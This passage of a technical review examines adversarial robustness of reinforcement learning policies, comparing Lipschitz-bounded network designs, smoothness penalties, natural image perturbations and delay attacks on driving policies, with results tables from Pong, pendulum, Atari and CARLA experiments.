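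Setting A = B = I/√2 and Ψ = diag(0.1, 10) shows the Sandwich layer's advantage. The layer then multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, applies the activation, and multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10. This is the earlier example in which the product of the layer norms is 100 but the true gain is 1. A Sandwich layer can represent it under a cap of 1, whereas spectral normalisation would divide each matrix by 10 and leave a gain of 0.01. A spectrally normalised network could reach a gain of 1 with other weights, but its gain stays below the cap whenever neighbouring layers stretch most in different directions.

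### Penalties during training

The alternative is to leave the layers alone and add a penalty for sensitivity to the training objective. This discourages steep responses at the states the agent visits, but it guarantees no limit. *DAMP* (2026), a training method for walking humanoids, penalises the average, over visited states and the actions taken there, of

‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖².

The penalty is the squared length of the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the observation. Suppose the action comes from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and the same standard deviation σ in every component and every state. The gradient is then Jᵀ(a − μ)/σ², where J is the Jacobian of the mean, and its squared length averaged over the sampled actions is ‖J‖²_F/σ². Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the mean respond less to the observation or by increasing σ.

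For the toy policy tanh(3x + 4y) with σ = 0.5, the penalty is 5²/0.5² = 100 at the origin but only about 0.01 at (1, 0). A perturbation of size 0.5 at (1, 0) can still move the action by 0.53.

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) compares this gradient penalty with others on three simulated tasks, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the observations. With one training algorithm, the penalty left the actions jittery on a double pendulum, and it did not reliably smooth them in the other cases. The paper attributes these results to the penalty acting only on an extremely small region around each state. The regulariser of Zhang and colleagues avoids this limitation by searching the whole ball for the largest change in action.

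Other penalties compare actions at successive time steps. The method of Kwak and Hwang includes a term that grows with the magnitude of the second difference, a(t+1) − 2a(t) + a(t−1). The second difference is 0 for the actions (0, 0.5, 1) and −2 for (0, 1, 0), so the term suppresses rapid reversals but permits steady change.

Every penalty needs a weight, which researchers usually choose by training with several values. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) instead adjust the weight during training. They set a target for performance under the worst attack, raise the weight when an estimate of that performance falls below the target, and lower it otherwise.

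Their theory also clarifies what a smoothness penalty can achieve. They correct the constant in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues to 2·max|R|/(1 − γ)², the figure of 20,000 computed earlier for γ = 0.99, and then derive a bound with two parts. The first part depends on how much worse than average the actions under attack are. The second is the average change in the action distribution, multiplied by

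2γ·max|A|/(1 − γ)²,

where A is an action's advantage, the expected return it adds compared with the policy's usual behaviour. If no action in a task is better or worse than usual by more than 0.01, this factor is 198 instead of 20,000. The same sensitivity then comes with a guarantee about a hundred times stronger, because the task is forgiving.

### The pendulum experiment

Barbara and colleagues trained pendulum policies with PPO, using either ordinary layers or Sandwich layers with various caps on sensitivity. Both kinds of network had about the same number of weights, and the results were averaged over ten policies per configuration and 1,024 random starting states. They tuned the training settings for the ordinary networks and reused them for the Sandwich networks, so any benefit from tuning went to the ordinary ones.

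They disturbed the policies with a delay, which made them act on old observations, and with an observation attack limited by an ℓ2 budget. Because their simulator was differentiable, they could use gradient descent to lower the return directly, planning 50 steps (2.5 seconds) at a time. This makes the attack a stronger test than a myopic one that only tries to change the action.

Without interference, an ordinary policy and a Sandwich policy with a cap of 4 performed about the same, scoring −153 and −157. But either a delay of 0.1 seconds or an attack with a budget of 0.11 stopped the ordinary policy from keeping the pendulum upright. The Sandwich policy kept it upright in both cases, with only minor oscillations under attack. With a cap of 4, such an attack can change the torque by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 newton metres, whereas near one of the ordinary policy's sharp boundaries it can flip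 the torque from −1 to 1.

Robustness to both disturbances fell steadily as the cap rose. But a cap of 3 impaired control of the pendulum, while policies with higher caps all reached about the same final reward in training. The best cap was therefore just above the level at which the policy could no longer control the pendulum well. Barbara and colleagues suggest that networks with caps below that level may be unable to represent any good policy, because the best one is not smooth.

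### The Pong experiment

For Pong, they compared an ordinary convolutional network with all four Lipschitz-bounded designs, each with caps of 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100. They trained four policies per setting and tested them over 20 games. Pong is not differentiable, so they used projected gradient descent to maximise the change in the network's output at each step, in either the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. They also tested the policies against uniform random noise.

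The table gives each policy's average score without disturbances, where 21 is the maximum, and the smallest disturbance of each type that made it lose on average. The lower bound is the largest ratio that gradient ascent found. The disturbance sizes appear to be on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, since the noise reaches 35. If so, the ordinary network lost to an ℓ∞ attack of about 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used.

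| Design | Cap | Clean score | Lower bound | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 738 | 19.5 | 0.38 | 18.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 1.21 | 24.7 | 9.80 | 0.21 | 15.0 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 42.4 | 21.3 | 0.49 | 21.5 |
| AOL | 60 | 1.31 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 0.52 | 12.4 |
| AOL | 100 | 8.85 | 17.4 | 42.3 | 1.20 | 23.6 |
| Cayley | 5 | 13.6 | 4.56 | 106 | 1.52 | 23.7 |
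| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 8.99 | 154 | 1.59 | 28.7 |
| Cayley | 20 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 129 | 1.36 | 23.1 |
| Cayley | 60 | 20.6 | 34.8 | 67.4 | 0.98 | 20.9 |
| Cayley | 100 | 20.4 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 0.76 | 17.1 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 4.16 | 183 | 2.01 | 33.4 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 6.90 | over 200 | 2.08 | 35.0 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 20.2 | 12.4 | 99.2 | 1.53 | 30.8 |
| Sandwich | 60 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 58.1 | 0.94 | 23.9 |
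| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 0.63 | 20.1 |

Within the Sandwich design, policies with lower sensitivity withstand much stronger attacks. As the lower bound on sensitivity falls from 42.5 to 6.90, the size of the ℓ2 attack needed to beat the policy rises from 43.3 to over 200. At the tightest cap, it drops back to 183 and the clean score is also lower, but Barbara and colleagues note that those policies may not have finished training.

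The ratio predicts much less across designs. Three rows have lower bounds of 42.4, 42.5 and 47.0, but the attacks that beat their policies have sizes of 21.3, 43.3 and 54.0. AOL with a cap of 60 and Cayley with a cap of 20 have similar lower bounds, 15.3 and 16.6, yet the Cayley policies withstood an attack almost seven times as large. For spectral normalisation and for AOL, the more sensitive of the two settings in the table was also the more robust.

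How well the policies play without an attack explains most of this. With a cap of 60, the spectrally normalised policies had a lower bound on sensitivity of 24.7, a thirtieth of the ordinary network's, but an attack of size 9.8 beat them, half the size that the ordinary network withstood. They won by only 1.21 points on average when not attacked, so an attacker had to take little more than a point per game from them, compared with 20 from the ordinary network.

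Rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the policies in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The rank correlation between the lower bound and the ℓ2 attack size is −0.9 for the five Sandwich rows. It is about 0 for the ten rows with a lower bound above 15, which include every design, but −0.95 for the ten rows with a clean score above 17, which include the ordinary, Cayley and Sandwich networks. The cut-off at 17 is natural because no clean score lies between 14.8 and 17.5, but it comes from looking at the results.

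The table omits six settings, spectral normalisation and AOL with caps of 5, 10 and 20, because their policies never learned to win. Their lower bounds ranged from 1.14 to 7.62 and their clean scores from −20.2 to −9.28. The least sensitive policies in the experiment hardly responded to the screen and lost almost every point. An attack could not lower their scores much further, so a robustness measure that counted only lost reward would rank them near the top. The cap itself was not too low for Pong, since Sandwich policies with a lower bound of 6.90 scored 19.5, while spectrally normalised policies with a lower bound of 6.05 scored −18.7.

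Even among policies that play well, the ratio predicts which is more robust better than it predicts by how much. The ordinary network's lower bound is 17 times that of the Sandwich policies with a cap of 100, but the attack needed to beat it is less than half as large, rather than a seventeenth. One likely reason is that the ordinary network has larger margins. Nothing stopped it from scaling up its action scores, which raises the ratio without making the actions easier to change. Barbara and colleagues did not report margins, so their results cannot confirm this.

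The ranking is different again under random noise. The Cayley policies with a cap of 100 were about a sixteenth as sensitive as the ordinary network and withstood an ℓ2 attack almost three times as large, but it took slightly less noise to beat them (17.1, against 18.7 for the ordinary network).

The Pong attack is limited as evidence because it maximises the change in output, which the caps are designed to limit. An attack that aims to reduce the return might narrow the differences between the policies, as PA-AD did for policies that had looked safe under MAD. The pendulum attack did aim to reduce the return, which makes the agreement between the two experiments more persuasive.

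### What later studies tested

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* studies policies that copy an expert. Its training method rescales each layer's weights to an adjustable norm and adds a penalty only if the product of the norms exceeds a cap. Each policy learned from 100 recorded expert runs and was then tested against random noise and two optimised attacks: Robust Sarsa and a network trained to find perturbations that change the action as much as possible. The table gives the average return without perturbation and the lowest average return under any of the three, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 for CartPole and 0.03 for the other tasks.

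| Task | Cap | Ordinary, clean | Capped, clean | Ordinary, lowest | Capped, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The capped policies did better under attack on every task and lost at most about 2 per cent of their clean return. A penalty that used adversarial perturbations to smooth the policy only around the training states gave almost no benefit at these budgets. The gains from the cap are uncertain. On Walker2d, the standard deviation across test runs was over 1,500 for both policies. The most damaging attack on the three robots again targeted the change in action, and Robust Sarsa barely reduced the return of the ordinary Walker2d policy, so an attacker that plans ahead might do much more damage. Caps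 that were too low reduced the clean return here too.

*Random noise.* Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, changed sensitivity indirectly, by giving policies a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training. They trained PPO policies to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, using five bonus sizes, including zero, and ten policies for each. They trained the policies without observation noise, then added Gaussian noise of three strengths and measured how much the cost of control rose.

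On the Lorenz system, larger bonuses tended to produce both a lower product of layer norms and a smaller rise in cost. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, both measures improved up to an intermediate bonus and worsened at the largest. The two measures moved together even where the trend reversed, and this is fairly good evidence that the product of norms tracks robustness to random noise. But the product is only an upper bound on sensitivity, and the study includes no optimised attack.

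Kwak and Hwang measured only the return and a smoothness score, which rises with the strength and frequency of oscillations in the actions. With PPO, their method cut this score from 1.709 to 0.179 on Hopper and from 1.764 to 0.345 on Walker. With a simulated robot arm, it reduced the average distance from the target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. These gains are useful for a machine that shaking would otherwise damage, but they do not show how the policy would respond to false observations.

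*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) also aims at smooth motion, but replaces the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation to save graphics memory. Spectral normalisation can be a sensible choice for smooth motion despite its poor results in Pong, because a policy for a walking robot may not need the same sensitivity as one that plays a game from images.

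He and Nakamura tested humanoids with pushes, loads and uneven ground. In simulated walking, using a penalty to cap the norm of the policy's Jacobian at 2.0 reduced jitter in the actions by 15 per cent and energy use by a third. Their stiffness-based constraint helped a real robot's hand settle in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4 after a 2.5-kilogram weight jerked it downwards. It also roughly halved the body's rotational shaking when the robot stepped on foam pads. All of these disturbances change the robot's true state, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the policies withstand false observations.

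An earlier approach, from *Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2024), smoothed the value estimate instead of the policy. It trained agents against the worst nearby state, which it found from the gradient of the value estimate. That gradient can be badly wrong early in training, so the approach penalised the estimate for changing too much between a state and its perturbed version.

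The policies were tested in 121 versions of each environment with different masses and friction, which changed the physics but left the observations accurate. On Hopper, the average return over these versions was 2,132 for the method with the penalty, 1,617 for a similar method without it, and 1,522 for ordinary SAC. On HalfCheetah, the method with the penalty did worse than both. With four training runs per method, most of its gains were not statistically significant. A smoother value estimate may also produce a smoother policy, since the policy learns from it. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* suggests that this indirect effect explains some of the good results reported in earlier smoothing studies.

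### The cost in clean return

Lower sensitivity need not reduce clean return. In Pong, Sandwich policies with a cap of 20 scored 20.2, as good as the ordinary network's 20.1, and withstood an ℓ2 attack five times as large. Reducing the cap to 10 lowered the score by 0.7 points and at least doubled the size of the attack needed. Reducing it to 5 lowered the score by another 2 points and made the policies less robust. Clean return is therefore a useful guide when choosing a cap, because once clean return starts to fall sharply, a tighter cap is unlikely to improve robustness.

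When a more robust policy earns less reward without an attack, the cause can be the design of the layers, as with spectral normalisation in Pong, or the difficulty of training. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied the difficulty of training in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary they could find, which targets robustness directly and does not limit sensitivity. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, gives the share of runs that would have to face the worst attack for the robust policy to earn more reward overall.

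| Task | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Ordinary, worst attack | Robust, worst attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 44% |

The robust policies lost between 32 and 72 per cent of the clean return. Judged by average reward alone, that loss is worthwhile only if attacks are very common, though an operator may still prefer a robust policy if a single failure would be catastrophic.

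Li and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable in principle. Their theory covers only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged, so a policy that always takes the best action, even when the observation is false, is optimal with and without an attack. In practice, when trained against a strong adversary, the policy gets stuck at one of many points where the gradient vanishes although the return is still low. They therefore vary the adversary's strength during training, which consistently gave better results than always using the strongest one.

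### When a sharp policy is the right one

Li and colleagues' argument fails if a small perturbation can reach a state that calls for a different action. Some tasks would then require high sensitivity, and limiting it would reduce performance on them however much the layers or training improved.

Balance is one reason. The unstable one-variable system needed a ratio of at least 0.2 to keep errors from growing, and real robots seem to have a similar minimum. In He and Nakamura's experiments, lowering the cap on the humanoid's Jacobian below 2.0 made control unstable.

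Another reason is that sometimes two actions are good but nothing in between is. Suppose a robot is heading for a pole and x is its sideways distance from the pole's centre line. It should steer fully left (−1) if x is negative and fully right (1) if x is positive. Any continuous policy that steers both ways must steer straight ahead at some point in between, and there the robot hits the pole. If the steering is 4x, clipped to between −1 and 1, it is below half strength whenever the robot is within 0.125 of the centre line. If the steering is 2,000x, clipped the same way, that distance shrinks to 0.00025.

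An attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.1 can reverse the sharp policy's steering when the robot is near the centre line. One reversal does almost no harm, because left and right are about equally good there, but repeated reversals make the robot weave into the pole. The smooth policy is no safer, since near the centre line it may hit the pole without any attack. Giving the robot a memory would be better, so that it picks a side and keeps to it. A policy with memory also avoided most of the harm in the grid of traps that Zhang and colleagues built.

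The pendulum policy also has sharp boundaries, but smoothing them worsened the score by only 4 points out of about 150. A torque between the two extremes makes the swing a little slower, whereas steering between left and right leads to a collision. How much a low ratio hurts performance therefore depends on how bad the intermediate actions are, which has to be measured for each task.

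## Perturbations that a norm does not describe

The fifth premise is that the norm ball contains the perturbations that matter, but many ordinary disturbances lie far outside a small ball. A knocked camera shifts or rotates the whole image, a change in the light alters every pixel, and a slow connection delivers old frames. A perturbation ratio measured for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel gives no information about these disturbances, however accurate the measurement. A certified global bound covers them, but for changes this large it usually rules out almost no actions.

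### How large a one-pixel move is

A black image (brightness 0) contains one white square (brightness 1) that is two pixels wide. The square moves one pixel to the right. In each of the two rows it occupies, the pixel at its old left edge changes from 1 to 0, and the pixel at its new right edge changes from 0 to 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
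| Before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four pixels change by 1 over the two rows, so the move has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of √4 = 2. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 has an ℓ2 size of 84/255 ≈ 0.33. The one-pixel move is therefore about six times as large in the ℓ2 norm and 255 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm.

Deleting the square also changes four pixels by 1, so it has the same ℓ2 size as moving the square by one pixel. Moving it two pixels or to the far side of the screen changes eight pixels and has a size of 2.83. Brightening the whole frame by 0.05, which a person might not notice, has a size of 84 × 0.05 = 4.2, larger than any of these.

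Enlarging the norm ball until it includes the harmless changes therefore does not solve the problem. If the square is the ball in Pong, a good player ignores a change in its brightness but has to react to a change in its position. A policy that kept the same action within an ℓ2 distance of 4.2 could not follow the ball.

### Adversarial training moves the sensitivity

Ezgi Korkmaz has examined in several papers how training for robustness inside a norm ball affects a policy's other sensitivities. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) compared ordinary Atari policies trained with double DQN to policies trained with SA-DDQN, which adds the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues. Korkmaz counts SA-DDQN as adversarial training.

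For RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, Korkmaz searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the policy's action, with an ℓ∞ size below 1/255, the budget that SA-DDQN guards against. A Fourier transform then split each perturbation into patterns of different spatial frequency. A low-frequency pattern resembles gradual shading across the screen, while a high-frequency one alternates from pixel to pixel. In all three games, the perturbations that worked on SA-DDQN policies were more concentrated at low frequencies. (Their existence does not contradict a valid certificate, which covers particular observations and leaves others open to attack.)

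In a second experiment, Korkmaz blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded how much value the policy estimated its new action would lose. Dividing the ℓ1 norm of the resulting map by its ℓ2 norm shows how concentrated the sensitivity is. If k pixels mattered equally and the rest not at all, the ratio would be √k, so squaring it gives an equivalent number of sensitive pixels.

| Game | Ordinary policy | SA-DDQN policy |
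|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

In some games, the ordinary and SA-DDQN policies were also sensitive to different pixels. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy's sensitive pixels were in several rows of an area the agent cannot visit, while the SA-DDQN policy's were in a single column elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two policies' sensitivity maps looked similar.

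Korkmaz concluded that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates others. The RoadRunner maps support this, but depending on fewer pixels could also be an improvement. Blacking out a white pixel is a change 255 times the training budget, so the test provides little evidence about behaviour within that budget. A second map, based on action probabilities instead of values, was almost equally spread out for both kinds of policy.

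### Sensitive directions shared between games

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether an attacker needs a new perturbation for every frame. The method computes a perturbation for one randomly chosen state, scales it to a fixed ℓ2 length and adds it to every observation in another run. Korkmaz chose the length so that random noise of the same length did little harm.

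The table gives the impact on ordinary policies. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means a score as low as that of an agent that always picks the worst action. The perturbations came from the elastic-net method, which favours changing few pixels.

| Game | New perturbation for each state | One perturbation, same game | One perturbation, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
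| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In JamesBond, one fixed perturbation did six times as much harm as perturbations computed separately for each state. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while the separately computed ones pushed it towards a different action each time.

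How well a perturbation transfers between games depends on the method that produced it. The Carlini–Wagner method searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the action. A perturbation it produced in another game had an impact of 0.92 in RoadRunner and 0.97 in Pong, but less than 0.04 in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

Perturbations computed on ordinary policies also harmed SA-DDQN policies. Perturbations from the same game had impacts of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. Perturbations from a different game had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66, respectively. Random noise had an impact of at most 0.06.

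This is good evidence that the two training methods leave policies sensitive to some of the same directions, but it does not show that SA-DDQN failed within the perturbation budget it was trained for. Korkmaz set the length of the perturbation by the effect of noise, and noise has little effect for its size when the input has so many dimensions. For example, Kos and Song found noise of up to 0.02 almost harmless in Pong, yet it has the same ℓ2 size as changing every pixel by about 3/255.

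### Shifts, rotations and brightness

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, replaced computed perturbations with changes that a camera or video link might cause: altered brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two and slight changes of perspective. None uses knowledge of the policy, although their strength varied from game to game.

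Small shifts and rotations of the image often made ordinary policies fail. In BankHeist, shifting the image by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985, and rotating it by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997. In Pong, a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other lowered the score to −21, the lowest possible. In JamesBond, a one-pixel shift had an impact of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

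Korkmaz then applied the same settings to policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL in BankHeist and Pong. Nearly all the policies collapsed, so this comparison is weak evidence about which training method is better. The impact on an adversarially trained policy was never more than 0.04 above the impact on the ordinary one. In BankHeist, blur hardly affected the SA-DDQN policy (an impact of 0.003) but had an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary policy.

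The claim that adversarial training makes policies *less* robust is based on a further test in which Korkmaz varied the strength of four of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel eliminated almost all of an adversarially trained policy's performance but barely affected the ordinary policy. The brightness scale appears to run from 0 to 255, so the weakest of these changes is about 3/255, only three times SA-DDQN's training budget.

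The brightness result fits the 2021 finding, because a uniform change in brightness has the lowest possible spatial frequency. The result may also reflect SA-DQN's general weakness against perturbations beyond its training budget, but that would not explain why the ordinary policy performed better under the same change.

### Whether anyone would notice

Korkmaz calls these changes imperceptible and supports the claim with LPIPS, a distance between two images based on how differently they activate an image-recognition network. LPIPS tends to agree with human judgements of similarity. In 27 of the 30 combinations of game and natural change, the naturally altered image was closer to the original in LPIPS distance than the image produced by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

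That attack is an easy standard to beat because its perturbations were sometimes large, with an LPIPS distance of 0.61 in Pong. The brightness and contrast setting for Pong also multiplied each pixel by 1.7 and added 40, which turns a grey of 100 into 210. A person would surely notice that change with the two images side by side.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) independently retested rotations and shifts. They attacked DP-DQN, a defence that reconstructs the true observation using a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise). The table gives their results for Freeway, where an ordinary DQN scores 34.1 without an attack.

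| Change to the observation | Score | Steps with a changed action | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.0018 |
| Projected gradient descent, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.167 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.035 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 0.074 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.0175 |

The one-pixel shift changed the agent's action about seven times as often as the norm-bounded attacks did, but lowered the score by only a few points more. The shift's LPIPS distance was about 40 times that of the attack with a budget of 1/255. Whether natural changes are less visible than adversarial ones therefore depends on the attack used for comparison.

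Sun, Liu and colleagues agree with Korkmaz that small transformations can defeat the defence of Zhang and colleagues. They dispute how noticeable these changes are, arguing that people can see them or that a diffusion-based defence can largely undo them. They also point out that shifting the whole Pong screen leaves the ball in the same place relative to the paddles, so the right move stays the same.

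Their own attack, SHIFT, changes what the image means. It trains a diffusion model on ordinary play to generate plausible next frames, then steers the model towards frames that make the policy choose actions with low value in the true state. SHIFT-O starts from the true recent frames and might, for example, remove a pedestrian from the road. SHIFT-I continues from its own earlier false frames to build a consistent false scene, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

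SHIFT-O's images were closer to the true ones by LPIPS than those of any norm-bounded attack in the table, yet they did more damage. In Pong, attacking a quarter of the steps with SHIFT-O cut an SA-DQN policy's score from 21 to −20.8. Removing an object changes a few pixels greatly, so the edited image falls outside a small ℓ∞ ball even when the image as a whole is almost the same.

### What the defences promised

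The designers of these defences could reply that they claimed robustness only within a norm ball, not to rotated images. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced RADIAL, tests its policies with projected gradient descent at stated budgets. The defences do help within such budgets. Sun and colleagues, who designed PA-AD, found that SA-DQN and RADIAL policies were much harder to attack than ordinary ones, although these policies used one frame per observation instead of the usual four.

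The reply is correct about the certificates, which apply only within an explicitly stated ball. It is less convincing for broader claims, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, noted by Korkmaz, that SA-DQN is also more robust to natural noise in the agent's perception. The reply also doesn't address the brightness result, because an operator choosing between two policies needs to know whether gaining robustness inside the ball reduces robustness outside it.

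The evidence that adversarial training makes policies less robust to small transformations is still narrow. Korkmaz's comparisons use Atari games and variants of DQN, and average results over ten runs or episodes. Sun, Liu and colleagues independently support the claim that adversarially trained policies are vulnerable to these transformations, but not the stronger claim that ordinary policies withstand them better.

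### Detecting and diagnosing sensitive directions

If training cannot remove every sensitive direction, a system might at least recognise when an attacker is using one. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, do this by measuring curvature. Their method defines a loss that rises as the policy becomes less confident in its chosen action. It then works as follows:

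1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current observation.
2. Take a small step based on the sign of the gradient, and compute the actual loss there.
3. Subtract the loss that a straight-line prediction would give.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference is unusual compared with those in clean runs.

The difference is typically negative on clean observations, because the loss curves downwards there. An attacker's search tends to end where the loss curves downwards less, since otherwise another small step could improve the attack. The check requires only one gradient and two runs of the policy.

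In seven Atari games, with a threshold that raised false alarms on 1 per cent of clean observations, the method detected at least 99 per cent of fast gradient sign attacks and between 71 and 99 per cent of Carlini–Wagner attacks. When the attacker adapted to the detector, the detection rate fell to between 38 per cent in Seaquest and 85 per cent in RoadRunner. The experiments cover only computed perturbations. The theory gives no reason to expect an alarm for a rotated image, because rotating an image involves no search against the policy.

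*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) presents a method for finding the direction to which a policy is most consistently sensitive. The method computes the gradient of a similar loss at every state in a set of runs and finds the single direction that overlaps most with all these gradients. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the direction found under one condition accounts for the gradients under another.

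| Condition compared with a clean run | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another clean run | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Rotating or blurring the image largely changes the policy's most sensitive direction. Someone who has tested a policy only on clean, upright images therefore has little idea which further perturbations would harm it once the camera has slipped. The Pong scores are harder to interpret because even two clean runs agree only moderately.

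The same paper reports that in RoadRunner and Freeway, sensitivity fluctuated much more over time in adversarially trained policies than in ordinary ones. That would help an attacker who can choose when to perturb the input. But Korkmaz standardised the gradients before plotting them, so the result shows larger swings relative to each policy's own average, not necessarily higher peaks.

### Delayed data from one sensor

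A delayed observation is real data, but it can be wrong about the present because it describes an earlier moment. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, use such delays to attack driving policies that combine a camera image with numerical readings such as speed. Their split temporal adversary replaces the current data from one of these sources with data from ten steps earlier and leaves the other unchanged. Each input looks normal by itself, but the two no longer describe the same moment.

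The name refers to the attacker's two separate decisions of when to attack and which source to delay. A network trained by reinforcement learning makes both decisions. It receives as input the policy's inputs, the action the policy would take without an attack, and the number of attacks left, but has no access to the policy's weights.

Xiong and Chang bound the effect of a delay on the action. If the policy has a Lipschitz constant of L, the action changes by at most

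L × Δ,

where Δ is the distance between the delayed data and the current data. Suppose the throttle setting changes by at most 0.1 for each metre per second of measured speed. If the car has slowed from 10 to 6 metres per second during the delay, Δ is 4 and the throttle setting can change by at most 0.4. If the speed has stayed constant, Δ is 0 and the delay does nothing. An attacker therefore does best when conditions are changing quickly.

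For a camera image, Δ can be very large. In the white-square example, a delay in which the square moves two pixels gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.83. A second formula approximates the change in action by multiplying the policy's Jacobian with respect to the delayed source's encoded features by the change in those features. This suggests delaying a source whose features change quickly and strongly affect the action. However, the approximation holds only for small changes, and the features may change too much over ten steps of driving.

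The experiments used dense traffic in the CARLA driving simulator. Each run lasted up to 50 steps, and the attacker could interfere in at most 30 of them. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. DARRL is designed to resist worst-case observations, and the last row shows results for a policy based on a vision-language model, which interprets images and text.

| Policy | No attack | Random delays, one source | Random delays, both sources | Projected gradient descent | Split temporal adversary |
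|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Vision-language model | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 62 |

Random delays did little harm, so the damage came mainly from choosing which source to delay and when. The attack on the vision-language policy delayed only the images, because the text instruction never changes during a run. For SAC, the delay attack's lead over projected gradient descent was 1.4 percentage points, or about four collisions in 250 runs, which is too small to mean much.

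The PPO policy was more vulnerable than the DARRL policy to delays but less vulnerable to projected gradient descent, so ranking them by one kind of attack would have given the wrong order for the other. Xiong and Chang trained all three reinforcement learning policies in their main comparison on clean observations, so the DARRL result cannot be used to judge adversarial training. They also did not report the policies' Lipschitz constants, so the collision rates measure the effect of the attack but cannot be used to check the bound.

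Barbara and colleagues' pendulum experiment is some evidence that lower sensitivity helps against delays, as the bound suggests. The experiment delayed the whole observation, so its parts were still consistent with one another, whereas the split temporal adversary combines old and new data.

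## What attacks, certificates and benchmarks establish

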